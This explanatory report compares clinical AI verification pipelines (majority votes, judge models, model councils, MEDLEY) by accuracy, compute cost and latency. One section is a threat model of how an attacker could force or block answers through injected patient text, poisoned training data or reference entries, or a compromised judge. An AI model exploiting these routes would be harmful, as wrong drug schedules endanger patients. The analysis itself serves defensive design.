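# Redundant verification in clinical AI: what it costs in compute and latency, and how much harder it makes an attack

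## What a redundant verification pipeline is and what an attacker wants from it

Redundant verification in clinical AI means having more than one model, or a model and a separate check, work on the same case before an answer reaches a clinician. Most recent designs use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. Developers therefore add a second opinion, as hospitals do to guard against human error, usually to improve accuracy. Some also argue that redundancy improves security, because an attacker who wants the software to give a wrong answer must fool several parts of it instead of one.

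Suppose a clinician asks how a patient with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate. The normal schedule is one dose a week, and patients have died after taking the weekly dose every day. In a single-model system, the software combines the question with the patient's notes and sends both to the model, and the clinician reads the model's answer. If the answer says "daily" instead of "weekly", only the clinician can catch the error.

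A verification pipeline sends the same notes and question to more than one model or tool. For example, a lookup tool might fetch the methotrexate entry from a drug reference. Five models then read the entry and each propose a schedule, and a short program releases "once a week" because four of the five proposed it. A component is any part whose output can change the released answer. This pipeline has seven components, counting the lookup tool and the short program as well as the five models. The aggregation rule combines the outputs into one answer, the collective output, which the clinician sees.

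### Four ways to arrange the components

In the simplest arrangement, models answer in parallel and a program counts their votes. In *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification*, Hamed and Rocha (2026) describe a pipeline of this kind that they built at Binghamton University to match loosely worded symptoms, such as "puffy face", to official entries in the Symptom Ontology, a controlled vocabulary that gives each symptom an identifier. For each symptom, a search tool retrieves the thirty closest entries and adds them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). Seven small open models then each pick the best match from the same thirty entries, and four votes make a majority.

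The input was 10,000 symptom terms that ChatGPT had generated, with no patient records. At least four models agreed on 76.85% of the terms, and two or three agreed on the remaining 23.15%. Binghamton University's *AI without hallucinations* (2026) announced this as a result with no hallucinations, meaning no invented answers. But the percentages measure agreement, not correctness, and the prompt limited the models to thirty real entries, which nearly guaranteed a valid identifier. Hamed and Rocha judged the low-vote matches to be right in meaning, yet one of the twenty matches in their published sample links "copper glycosylation deficit" to memory impairment. Another maps "copper-coloredwillappearinjson", which looks like a formatting slip in the generated data, to darkening of the skin.

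A final model can replace the count. *Second Opinion Matters* (Kumthekar, Tilley and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, the Consensus Mechanism, from the clinical AI vendor Sully AI. A triage model reads the case and chooses medical specialties. A separate model for each specialty returns a probability for every possible answer, and software combines the probabilities. The final model then reads the specialty models' reasons and the combined probabilities, and writes the answer.

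On 500 questions from MedXpertQA, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, the system scored 61.2%, against 53.0% for o3-high, the best single model in the comparison. On 500 synthetic patients, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52.0% of cases, against 45.2%. The size of the gain is less certain on MedMCQA, another question set, where the lead over o3 is 9.1 points in the abstract but 2.7 in the results table. Kumthekar and colleagues have not tried the system in a clinic, and they concede that it is expensive and slow.

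In the second arrangement, a checker reviews the answers from one or more models. *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* describes one such system for acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. Two models from different companies answer independently, and an arbitration module weighs their confidence and tests the answers against coded rules from a treatment guideline.

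A checker's benefit depends heavily on what it can check against. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), rechecking doubtful answers gained 0.2 percentage points when the model only evaluated them again, and 4.2 points when it could also read definitions from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary. Those definitions do not include treatment guidelines, so errors on management questions remained. The methotrexate schedule is a management question.

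Checkers can also make mistakes by approving something wrong or rejecting something right. *Ontology- and LLM-based Data Harmonization for Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2025) compared a model's verdicts on proposed matches between medical terms with those of a human expert. The two agreed in 1,285 cases. The model approved 98 matches that the expert had rejected, and rejected only 18 that the expert had accepted. An attacker needs an approval, so a checker that errs more often towards approval helps the attacker.

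Models can also exchange answers before the pipeline returns a result. In *Collaborative intelligence in AI* (*PLOS Digital Health*, 2025), Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues ran five copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as a "council" on 325 text-only questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A facilitator, also running on GPT-4, compared the five answers. If they differed, it summarised the reasoning on each side, wrote a question about the point of difference and sent everything back to all five copies, repeating this until the answers matched.

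One question was how a woman's circulatory reflexes change when she lies down after standing. Three copies answered that the pressure sensors in the neck artery become more active, and two answered that they hold steady or become less active. The facilitator then asked whether the body's own control of blood pressure could reduce the need for that activity.

The council ended on the right answer for 308 of the 325 questions, while a simple majority of the first-round answers was right on 298. Among the 65 questions that went to discussion, the discussion corrected 10 of 19 wrong majorities and overturned 2 of 46 right ones. The gain is real but based on small numbers (the odds ratio is 5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 22.8). It is also limited, because the council never reached a correct answer that none of its members had given at the start.

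The last arrangement shows the clinician where the models disagree. Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026), in *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, sent identical case descriptions to more than 30 language models and grouped the diagnoses by the share of models that gave them. A diagnosis from at least 30% of the models is "primary", one from 10 to 29% is "alternative", and anything rarer is "minority". The clinician sees all three groups, with notes on which models gave each diagnosis. The paper illustrates the intended benefit with an invented patient, a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin with chest pain, fatigue and intermittent fever. A single model suggests viral myocarditis. Four models together also suggest pericarditis, anxiety disorder and familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease that the single model's answer would have left out.

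Abtahi and colleagues ran 12 synthetic cases and do not claim clinical accuracy. Agreement on the leading diagnosis ranged from 48% to 95%, but some of the highest figures are for diagnoses that don't match the case label: congestive heart failure for the case labelled sarcoidosis (95%) and post-traumatic stress disorder for the case labelled Wilson's disease (90%). Whatever the cause, these mismatches are a good reason not to treat agreement as correctness. A model's country of origin also predicted little about its answers, and European models mentioned familial Mediterranean fever less often than American ones did.

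### What each aggregation rule makes easy

A majority rule releases an answer if more than half of the components support it, while a unanimity rule requires the support of all of them. Both are *k*-of-*n* rules, which release an answer when at least *k* of the *n* components support it.

Assume that every component left alone gives the right answer. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker must bring *k* components round to it. To block any answer, it need only pull enough components away from the right one to leave fewer than *k*, which takes *n* − *k* + 1. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so each vote added to the threshold makes forcing one component harder and blocking one component easier. With seven components:

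| Votes required | Components needed to force a wrong answer | Components needed to block an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (majority) | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 (unanimity) | 7 | 1 |

In the methotrexate case, if the pipeline requires unanimity, an attacker must get all seven models to write "daily" for that answer to reach the clinician. If even one model gives a different answer, the clinician gets no answer at all.

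The table's assumption is generous because models also err without an attack, and each one that makes the error the attacker wants is one fewer to fool. Models can also split their votes among different answers. The Binghamton workflow assigned an entry to every term, even those with only two or three votes, so fewer than four matching models decided the result for nearly a quarter of the terms.

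Unanimous answers can also be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a system that draws eight answers from one model and, if they differ, retrieves evidence and asks again, for up to eight rounds. On the MedQA benchmark, all eight answers matched in the first round for 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues add a rule that withholds an answer if the eight never converge. The rule is sensible for safety, but it lets an attacker who can prevent convergence stop the system from answering.

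Pooling probabilities changes the count. The Consensus Mechanism begins with a weighted geometric mean: for each answer *X*, it multiplies the specialists' probabilities together after raising each to the power of that specialist's weight,

P(X) ∝ ∏ pᵢ(X)^wᵢ, where the weights wᵢ sum to 1.

In an example with two possible answers, "weekly" and "daily", and five specialists of equal weight, four specialists give "weekly" a probability of 0.9, and the fifth, which the attacker controls, gives it 0.0001. The pooled scores are about 0.146 for "weekly" and 0.158 for "daily", so the one extreme specialist outweighs the four confident ones. The system then adds a bonus for answers that many specialists rank high, which favors "weekly" by an amount the designers can tune.

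Under a judge rule, the votes are only advisory and the last model decides. Kumthekar and colleagues reasonably want that model to be able to side with a lone specialist who has the better clinical argument. But this gives the attacker a route that counting models doesn't measure, since one persuasive wrong rationale, or direct control of the judge, might be enough.

An attacker would have to approach MEDLEY's tiers differently. With exactly thirty models, the attacker would need nine to lift a false diagnosis into the primary group and 22 to push the true one out of it. It would be easier to bury the true diagnosis among distracting alternatives. In one of the synthetic cases, on the kidney disease IgA nephropathy, the models produced 58 alternatives with no attacker present.

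### What the attacker can reach

A threat model sets out what an attacker can control and what it is trying to achieve. A verification pipeline offers five places to interfere:

- The patient's text or image. The attacker writes or alters something that the pipeline reads as part of the case, such as a referral letter or a scan. This takes no access to the hospital's software, and where every model receives the same case description, as in MEDLEY, one altered letter reaches them all.
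- A component. The attacker runs one of the models or tampers with it. A pipeline that draws on many suppliers gives it more places to try.
- The training data. Planted examples can teach a model a wrong schedule before the hospital installs it. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that disagreement with unaffected models would expose the damage.
- The reference source. A false entry in the drug reference misleads every component that consults it. The SNOMED CT result makes this worrying, because nearly all of that checker's benefit came from the source.
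- The combining step. This may be a few lines of counting code, the council's facilitator or a judge model. MEDLEY has one as well, despite its emphasis on plurality: by default a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, synthesises the output of all the others.

An attacker may want a wrong answer or a delay. The wrong answer may have to be a specific one, such as "daily" for methotrexate, or any error may do. Studies differ in which they count as success, so an attack success rate means little without its definition. An attacker can cause delay by keeping the models disagreeing, which is easier than bringing them all to the same mistake. On questions that went to discussion, the GPT-4 council needed between 2.4 and 4.1 rounds on average to reach a correct answer, depending on the stage of the exam, and each round requires another set of model calls. A methotrexate prescription can usually wait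 that long, but an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis cannot.

The tests of MEDLEY, the Binghamton vote, the council and the Consensus Mechanism measured accuracy or agreement on ordinary inputs, and none included an attacker. Before adopting such a design, a hospital still needs to know how much computation, money and waiting time it requires compared with a specified single model, and what more an attacker must do to succeed. The answer to the second question is the pipeline's security gain, which is the fall in attack success, or the rise in the attacker's expected effort, when the pipeline replaces the single model.

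## How the extra compute and waiting time add up

Every model call costs money, but it adds to the waiting time only if a later step has to wait for it. Running five models in parallel costs five times as much as running one and may take barely longer. If the five run one after another instead, they take about five times as long as one model and cost at least as much as they would in parallel.

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Reading (input) and writing (output) have separate prices, so the cost of a pipeline is a sum over all its calls:

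cost = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the methotrexate question, the patient's notes and the drug reference entry come to 2,000 tokens and the answer to 500, one call costs $0.004 for input and $0.005 for output, or $0.009 in all. Five such calls cost $0.045. A judge model that reads the case and all five answers takes in 4,500 tokens and writes 500, which adds $0.014. The total is $0.059, so the pipeline's overhead ratio, its cost divided by that of a single call, is 6.6.

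The ratio depends on the baseline as much as on the pipeline, so it means little unless the vendor names the single model used for comparison. One call to Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, costs $0.036, so the Sonnet pipeline costs only 1.6 times as much. If the hospital builds the whole pipeline from Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 and $0.50, it pays about $0.003 per case, a third of the price of one Sonnet call.

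### What discussion adds

Discussion costs more because the models also read one another's answers. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, derive the token count for a common form of it, in which each model reads the case again in every round, together with all the answers from the round before. With *n* models, *R* rounds, a case of *q* tokens and answers of *a* tokens each:

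tokens read = nRq + n²(R − 1)a

tokens written = nRa

The square appears because each of the *n* models reads *n* answers, and the factor is *R* − 1 because there are no answers to read in the first round. Over three rounds, five models together read 30,000 tokens of case notes and 25,000 tokens of answers, and write 7,500 tokens. At the Sonnet price this costs $0.185. Ten models would read 100,000 tokens of answers over the same three rounds, and the total cost would rise to $0.47.

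| Arrangement | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost | Overhead ratio | Steps in series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 2,000 | 500 | $0.009 | 1.0 | 1 |
| One model, then a checker | 2 | 4,500 | 1,000 | $0.019 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Five models, votes counted by a program | 5 | 10,000 | 2,500 | $0.045 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Five models, then a judge | 6 | 14,500 | 3,000 | $0.059 | 6.6 | 2 |
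| Five models, three rounds of discussion | 15 | 55,000 | 7,500 | $0.185 | 20.6 | 3 |

The last row assumes that the models see only the latest round. If they keep the whole transcript, the number of tokens they read also grows with the square of the number of rounds. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the total for reading earlier answers as n²aR(R − 1)/2 tokens. For five models over five rounds, that is 125,000 tokens instead of 50,000.

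In a test by Wu and colleagues on school mathematics problems, three models had used about 59,000 tokens by the fifth round. This exceeded the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, so the researchers had to shorten the conversation history. Most of Anthropic's current models accept a million tokens, so the limit matters mainly for small models that a hospital runs on its own machines, where it can affect accuracy as well as cost. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) treats the window as shared space, where each message from another model leaves less room for a model's own reasoning, and an extra participant can make the group less accurate if the window is small.

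Much of the extra compute in a discussion between models comes from reading. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran ten copies of a small open model for three rounds and shortened the reasoning each copy passed on to about 140 tokens. Discussion still used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as a control in which each copy revised its own answer without seeing the others. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared discussion with a vote over nine separate answers from one model. The two methods produced nearly the same amount of text, but discussion involved about ten times as much reading, and its total token count was 2.3 to 4.1 times higher.

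Unlike the test of the GPT-4 council, neither experiment found that discussion improved accuracy over its control. Both used small models, mostly on mathematics and general knowledge questions, so they are better evidence about resource use than about clinical benefit.

Designers can reduce the squared term by having a facilitator summarize the discussion, as in the GPT-4 council. The amount of reading then grows with *n* instead of *n*², although each round includes one more call to wait for. They can also keep the group small. In the tests of *HCP-MAD* (2026), a discussion design meant to use fewer tokens, groups of more than two used far more tokens for similar accuracy. The design also ends a discussion early if the two models keep swapping answers, or if they disagree and neither changes its answer.

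### Waiting for the slowest call

Calls that run in series add their times together. Calls that run in parallel take as long as the slowest one, plus the time needed to combine the answers:

series: T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ

parallel: T = max(t₁, …, tₙ) + t(combine)

Many pipelines run some calls in parallel and others in sequence. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects clinical notes in three stages. Two models decide whether the note contains an error, two more find the sentence, and one rewrites it. In the first two stages, a third model breaks any tie. Suppose each call takes four seconds and each pair runs in parallel. A note with an error then takes 12 seconds if both pairs agree and 20 seconds if both disagree. The two extra calls raise the number of calls by 40% but the waiting time by 67%, because nothing else can run alongside them.

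With enough hardware, a vote among models running in parallel adds little to the typical wait. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) reports that a committee of seven models needed about seven times the computation of one model. The paper rates the increase in response time at only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. In load tests at the communications company Viasat, a committee of three models that ranks recommendations took at most 15% longer than a single model.

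Slow cases can become much more common even when the typical wait grows only slightly. Suppose a pipeline makes five calls in parallel and waits for every answer, and each call has an independent 5% chance of taking more than 10 seconds. All five calls finish within 10 seconds in 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, of cases. The other 22.6% take longer, so slow cases are more than four times as common as with a single call.

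A majority vote does not need every answer. Once three of the five models have answered "weekly", the other two cannot change the result, and the program can release it at once. If all the models agree, the wait exceeds 10 seconds only when at least three calls are slow. The probability of this is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12%. With early return, the five-model vote is therefore late far less often than a single model, which is late 5% of the time.

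The saving shrinks when the models disagree. If the first three answers are "weekly", "weekly" and "daily", the program needs a fourth, and if the fourth is also "daily", it needs the fifth. Difficult cases may well produce longer answers and more disagreement. If so, early return would help least in the cases where the wait is already longest.

Some aggregation rules can't release an answer until every model has replied. A unanimity rule can stop early only when models disagree, in which case it withholds the answer. A judge that reads all five answers has to wait for all five. In a discussion, each round needs every answer from the previous round. Five models over three rounds make 15 calls, and at the same 5% rate, the chance that at least one call is slow is 54%.

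Early return also saves more time than money, because the two late calls have already started and the hospital may have to pay for them. And the clinician cannot tell whether the two models that had not yet answered would have disagreed.

### When slow calls coincide

The 0.12% figure depends on the models' delays being independent, which is doubtful when the models share a provider. A surge in demand can slow every model on the provider's servers. All five calls may also count towards the same usage limit and travel over the same hospital internet connection. A very long set of notes takes every model longer to read. Each of these is a common cause, a single condition that makes several components fail together.

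Suppose the provider is overloaded 4% of the time and every call is then slow. At other times each call is slow about 1% of the time, independently, so any one call is still slow 5% of the time overall. The results for five calls are very different:

| | Independent delays | Mostly shared delays |
|---|---|---|
| One particular call is slow | 5% | 5% |
| At least one of five is slow | 22.6% | 8.9% |
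| At least three of five are slow | 0.12% | 4.0% |

When delays are shared, the slow calls fall on the same cases, so a pipeline that waits for all five answers is slow less often than when delays are independent. But early return loses nearly all of its benefit, because the chance of three slow calls rises about 35-fold. A hospital that measures only how often single calls are slow cannot tell whether delays are shared or independent. It has to record the times of all five calls for each case.

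Models from different companies should be less likely to fail together, provided they also run on different infrastructure. Anthropic, for example, sells its models directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A hospital that buys two companies' models through one of those platforms may lose both in the same outage.

### Costs outside the token count

A hospital that runs the models itself pays for hardware instead of tokens. At two bytes per parameter (a numerical value learned in training), a 13-billion-parameter model needs about 26 gigabytes of graphics processor memory before it processes any input, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140. Maloyan used four processors with 80 gigabytes each, enough for four of the smaller models or two of the larger ones.

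Several models can share a processor if they fit, but they slow one another down. Maloyan estimates that total throughput grows as the number of models raised to the power 0.7. By that estimate, four small models on one processor would handle about 2.6 times as many requests as one model, so each would run at roughly two thirds of its normal speed. Separate processors avoid most of this loss, but Maloyan's four models still reached at most 45 requests a second instead of the expected 56, a gap Maloyan attributes to coordination between them.

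Providers of rented models also limit how much a customer can send in a given time. A pipeline of five models and a judge makes six requests per case, so under a limit on requests it can handle only a sixth as many cases as a single model. Some requests also fail and have to be retried. If 1% of requests fail independently, retries add about 1% to the bill, but 5.9% of cases have at least one failed request. If the program waits 10 seconds before giving up on a request, each of those cases takes at least 10 seconds longer, unless the vote can go ahead without the missing answer.

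Prompt caching lowers the bill because the provider stores text that a model has already processed and charges less when a later call reuses it. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges $2.50 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.10 to read it, compared with the normal $2 for uncached text. If the five models and the judge are all copies of Sonnet and reuse the same 2,000-token case, the cost falls from $0.059 to $0.041, and the overhead ratio falls from 6.6 to 4.6.

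Caching has two drawbacks. Only later calls get the lower price, so the pipeline has to start one model before the others, which adds to the wait. Also, one model cannot reuse text that a different model has processed, so a committee of five different models saves nothing in the first round. Caching is therefore most useful when a pipeline runs identical copies of one model, which are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

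Anthropic also charges 10% more on recent models for processing that stays within the United States. It offers a 50% discount on work that can wait, which could suit an overnight review of old records but not a prescription. A "fast mode" for some models produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price, so a hospital can pay to recover some of the time that a pipeline adds. Token counts are hard to compare between models because Anthropic's newer ones split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones.

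The largest cost may be the clinician's time. If a clinical pipeline lacked a majority as often as the Binghamton vote did, about 23% of the time, and a clinician spent two minutes on each disagreement, 100 cases would require about 46 minutes of review. At an assumed $120 an hour, this comes to $92, while the five models and the judge cost $5.90 for the same 100 cases. Some disagreements would reflect real errors worth reviewing, but others would only be differences in wording, such as "once a week" and "every seven days". A program that recognised these as the same answer would save the hospital more than a cheaper model could.

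## Measured costs in clinical systems

Researchers have timed several clinical pipelines, which took 1.3 to about 60 times as long as a single model. The measurements come from benchmarks, synthetic records and a pilot in which clinicians reviewed a system's output on past emergency cases, and none comes from routine patient care.

The pipelines also use their extra calls differently. Some divide the task among models, while others have several models do the same part. Dividing a task adds overhead without producing a second opinion, so that overhead is a poor measure of the overhead of redundancy.

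### Dividing a task and repeating it

*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about Korean health screening results. It only divides the work among agents, each a model with its own instructions and reference documents. If someone asks how their blood pressure has changed, whether the change is worrying and what to do about it, the software sends each part to a different agent. The agents run in parallel, and a final model merges their answers.

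Kim and colleagues tried 120 such questions on synthetic records. Compared with the same software using only one agent to answer each question, the average wait rose from 14.72 to 19.22 seconds (1.31 times), the number of model calls from 2.98 to 5.08 (1.70 times) and the cost from $0.0095 to $0.0193 (2.02 times).

These ratios are low partly because the baseline was already a pipeline of about three calls. The baseline was also weak because the questions needed 2.31 agents on average, and a single agent left much of the question unanswered. Even so, the main judge model's score rose only from 1.695 to 1.797 out of 2, and critical failures were about as common in both versions (15.0% and 13.3% of answers). The agents do not check one another, and both versions run the same checks, such as a rule that deletes figures that don't match the patient's record. The doubled cost therefore produces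 fuller answers but no extra verification.

*RadAgents* (2026) divides a chest X-ray in a similar way. Five agents cover the airway, breathing, circulation, diaphragm and everything else. Only the agents needed for a question run, and they run in parallel to reduce latency. The developers acknowledge that the system needs more compute than a model that reads the image in one step. They considered the largest model they tested, which has 30 billion parameters, too compute-intensive to use for all five agents.

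Some systems divide the work among agents and repeat a little of it. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues, 2026) describes Vivaldi, a system modelled on an emergency team. A triage agent summarises the patient's history, a doctor agent forms hypotheses from the vital signs, a coder agent writes programs to analyse them, and a last agent writes the assessment. A consultant agent reads the same evidence as the doctor and criticises the doctor's analysis, so it comes closest to providing a second opinion. The team works for up to three rounds.

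Gabrielli and colleagues ran Vivaldi with five different models and compared each with a single prompt to the same model. Vivaldi used 13 to 38 times as many tokens. It took 5 times as long with Llama 4 Maverick and more than 14 times as long with GPT-5.2, which averaged 478 seconds and about 132,000 tokens per case. Much of GPT-5.2's overhead arose because the model often wrote "≤" where the programming language requires "<=", so the program failed and the coder agent had to try again. A developer could probably fix that fault in an afternoon, but Gabrielli and colleagues left it in the figures because working systems will have similar faults.

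MedGuards, the note-correction system from the previous section, divides its task into three stages and repeats the first two. Ma and colleagues timed it with Gemini 2.0 Flash on MEDEC, a set of clinical notes with at most one error each. A single call took 1.61 seconds per note and the pipeline took 6.99, or 4.3 times as long. The input grew from 1,927 tokens to 3,309, while the output grew from 48 to 2,448, because the models in the pipeline also write out their reasoning. At the prices in the paper, this raises the cost per note from $0.0002 to $0.0013, a factor of 6.2. The paper does not make clear whether its token counts are totals for each stage or averages per call. If they are averages, the cost ratio is closer to 11.

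The paper's cost table lists a 96.1% performance gain beside these figures, but that number matches the result on a different set of English notes. The average gain on MEDEC was 35.6%. Two doctors who scored 20 corrections from each version saw a smaller difference, from 0.425 to 0.483 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ma and colleagues also varied the number of models, which helps separate the two uses of extra calls. Averaged over five measures, one model doing everything scored 0.432, one model for each stage scored 0.454, and the full system, with second opinions and tie-breakers in the first two stages, scored 0.591. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from repetition. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of models, because a single model found the faulty sentence in 25.0% of notes in one arrangement and 50.1% in another.

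Frameworks for exam questions mostly repeat the task. In MedAgents, for example, models playing different specialists discuss a question until they agree. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfAgents*, timed it on MedQA with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Method | Time per question | Accuracy | Overhead ratio (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 2.1 s | 48.6% | 1 |
| Vote over several answers | 10.6 s | 51.2% | 5.0 |
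| ColaCare (group discussion) | 98.3 s | 60.8% | 47 |
| MedAgents (group discussion) | 113.4 s | 58.8% | 54 |

In a larger comparison in the same paper, one call took 1.17 seconds, ColaCare took 56.74 and MedAgents took 70.21. The two systems therefore took about 48 and 60 times as long as one call, similar to the ratios in the smaller comparison. Accuracies were much higher (78.8% for MedAgents), perhaps because the questions were different.

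### Why the ratios differ so much

The ratio of MedAgents' latency to that of a single call varies widely between tests. With DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues measured 126.05 seconds for MedAgents and 6.66 seconds for a single call. Both were slower than with GPT-4o, but the ratio fell from 60 to 19 because the single call slowed by a larger factor.

Ge, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Agents*, tested MedAgents again with GPT-5.2 on MedChain, a benchmark that follows a patient through five stages: referral, ordering tests, reading the results, diagnosis and treatment. MedAgents took 581 seconds per case. Ge and colleagues did not time one pass through the stages on its own, but three passes in series took 732 seconds, or about 244 seconds each. By that estimate, the overhead ratio is only 2.4.

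The table collects the measured ratios. The last three rows use the estimated single pass as their baseline.

| System | Task and model | Baseline | Time ratio | Tokens or cost ratio | Use of extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-checkup assistant | Screening questions, several models | One agent in the same software | 1.31 | 2.02 (cost) | Division |
| Vivaldi | Emergency vital signs, five models | One prompt | 5 to over 14 | 13 to 38 (tokens) | Mostly division |
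| MedGuards | Note correction, Gemini 2.0 Flash | One call | 4.3 | about 6 (cost) | Both |
| ColaCare | MedQA, GPT-4o | One call | 47 to 48 | – | Repetition |
| MedAgents | MedQA, GPT-4o | One call | 54 to 60 | – | Repetition |
| MedAgents | MedQA, DeepSeek-V3 | One call | 19 | – | Repetition |
| MedAgents | MedChain, GPT-5.2 | One pass through five stages | 2.4 | 3.1 (cost) | Repetition |
| ClinicalAgents | MedChain, GPT-5.2 | One pass through five stages | 1.5 | 1.6 (cost) | Mostly division |
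| Seven-run vote | MedChain, GPT-5.2 | One pass through five stages | 6.9 | 7.3 (cost) | Repetition |

Most of the spread in these ratios comes from differences in the baseline. A GPT-4o call that finishes in about a second probably produces very little text, so almost any discussion looks slow by comparison. A vendor that compares its product with a long single-model workflow can report a low ratio.

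The number of rounds also matters. Zhao and colleagues typically gave the discussion frameworks three agents and three rounds. Answer length has a separate effect because models usually take longer to write a token than to read one. In the larger GPT-4o comparison, ColaCare used 21% more tokens in total than MedAgents but wrote 14% fewer, and finished 19% sooner.

The health-checkup assistant made 70% more calls but took only 31% longer because it ran calls in parallel. The MedChain times are for calls run in series, where the seven-run vote took 1,681 seconds per case and a single run took 244. Running all seven in parallel might take little more than 244 seconds, but it would still use about seven times as much compute as a single run.

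### What the same money buys

A pipeline may beat a single model only because it uses more compute. A compute-matched comparison tests this by giving both sides similar amounts. Among the studies of these clinical systems, Ge and colleagues' comes closest to such a comparison. They ran the five-stage workflow three, five or seven times with GPT-5.2, took a majority vote, and compared the results with those of three multi-agent systems using the same model. In the main experiment, which used 2,023 cases, a single run scored 0.4521 on a 0-to-1 scale that averages six measures.

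| Method | Score | Tokens per case | Cost per case | Time in series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-run vote | 0.4573 | 45,265 | $0.1215 | 732 s |
| Five-run vote | 0.4579 | 76,058 | $0.2148 | 1,244 s |
| Seven-run vote | 0.4583 | 104,733 | $0.2962 | 1,681 s |
| MedAgents | 0.4547 | 44,599 | $0.1264 | 581 s |
| MedChain-Agents | 0.4880 | 30,892 | $0.0879 | 433 s |
| ClinicalAgents | 0.5107 | 23,438 | $0.0658 | 369 s |

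Increasing the number of runs from three to seven raised the score by 0.0010 but used 2.3 times the tokens and cost 2.4 times as much. MedAgents used about as many tokens as the three-run vote and scored slightly lower. The gap is too small to show that discussion is worse than voting, but these results give no evidence that it is better.

MedChain may be poorly suited to voting. Voting works well when answers are short and fixed, as in a multiple-choice exam, but MedChain requires lists of tests, image reports and treatment plans, which rarely match from one run to the next. Ma and colleagues had a similar problem with MedGuards. When they added a second model to the rewriting stage, the average score fell from 0.591 to 0.486, and they suggest that two valid corrections are hard to combine.

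ClinicalAgents, Ge and colleagues' system, performed best and cost the least. A controlling model selects which specialist agent to call next and goes back a stage if evidence is missing. The system can also look up guidelines and past cases, but it still scored 0.4962 without them, so much of the gain comes from better planning. Its token count is surprisingly low for a method that tries out several next steps before choosing one, and an independent replication would be useful. On four sets of standalone medical questions, its advantage was not statistically significant.

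Giving a model better context is often cheaper than adding more votes. In the main MedChain results, adding worked examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score to 0.4608, and retrieving reference documents raised it to 0.4610. Both scores are higher than the seven-run vote's. A single agent that alternated between reasoning and looking things up scored 0.4696, higher than MedAgents and two other multi-agent systems. Ge and colleagues don't report running costs for these three methods, but the first two add mainly input tokens.

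The pattern is stronger in the GPT-4o tests on MedQA, where two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 56.8% to 72.4% with no increase in time. MedAgents reached 78.8% but took 61 times as long as the prompt with examples. Each of these accuracies has a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain MedAgents' 6.4-point lead. On AfriMedQA, a set of African medical exam questions, the prompt with examples scored 60.9% and MedAgents scored 57.4%. With DeepSeek-V3, however, the examples lowered accuracy on three of the four question sets.

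In *RadAgents*, too, adding context improved scores more than adding agents. On the CheXbench questions, a single agent with the radiology workflow in its instructions answered 71.0% correctly. Splitting the work among specialist agents raised this to 71.5%, and letting the system look up similar X-rays raised it to 74.6%. On another benchmark, the split added 3.4 points and the lookup added 6.7. The single agent never had access to the lookup. With it, the single agent might have closed much of the gap with less compute.

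The hospital could also spend the money on a stronger model, since one call to Fable 5.2 costs less than the previous section's pipeline of five Sonnet models and a judge. Zhao and colleagues found that their pipeline, which holds a discussion only when the first answer is uncertain, scored 55% on MedQA with the small model GPT-4o-mini and took 19 seconds. A single call to GPT-4o scored 56.8% in 1.2 seconds.

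Ge and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their full system running on HuatuoGPT, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 0.433 on the five measures that don't involve images, while a single pass of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.457.

A stronger model working alone does not always replace the pipeline. On MEDEC, Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro alone detected errors about as well as MedGuards did with GPT-4o-mini (69.6% and 69.5%), but it found the faulty sentence in 31.8% of notes, compared with 53.5% for MedGuards. Clinicians need to know which sentence is wrong to correct the note, so the pipeline's extra calls were worthwhile.

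With the strongest models, extra structure can make the answer worse. In the Vivaldi pilot, six clinical experts produced 109 reviews of the explanations. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, which reason at length before answering, the average relevance score fell from 95.5 to 81.0 out of 100 when the pipeline replaced a single prompt. For the other three models, it rose from 87.0 to 97.4. The groups are small, but a hospital that already pays for a leading model has reason to test the pipeline against that model before buying.

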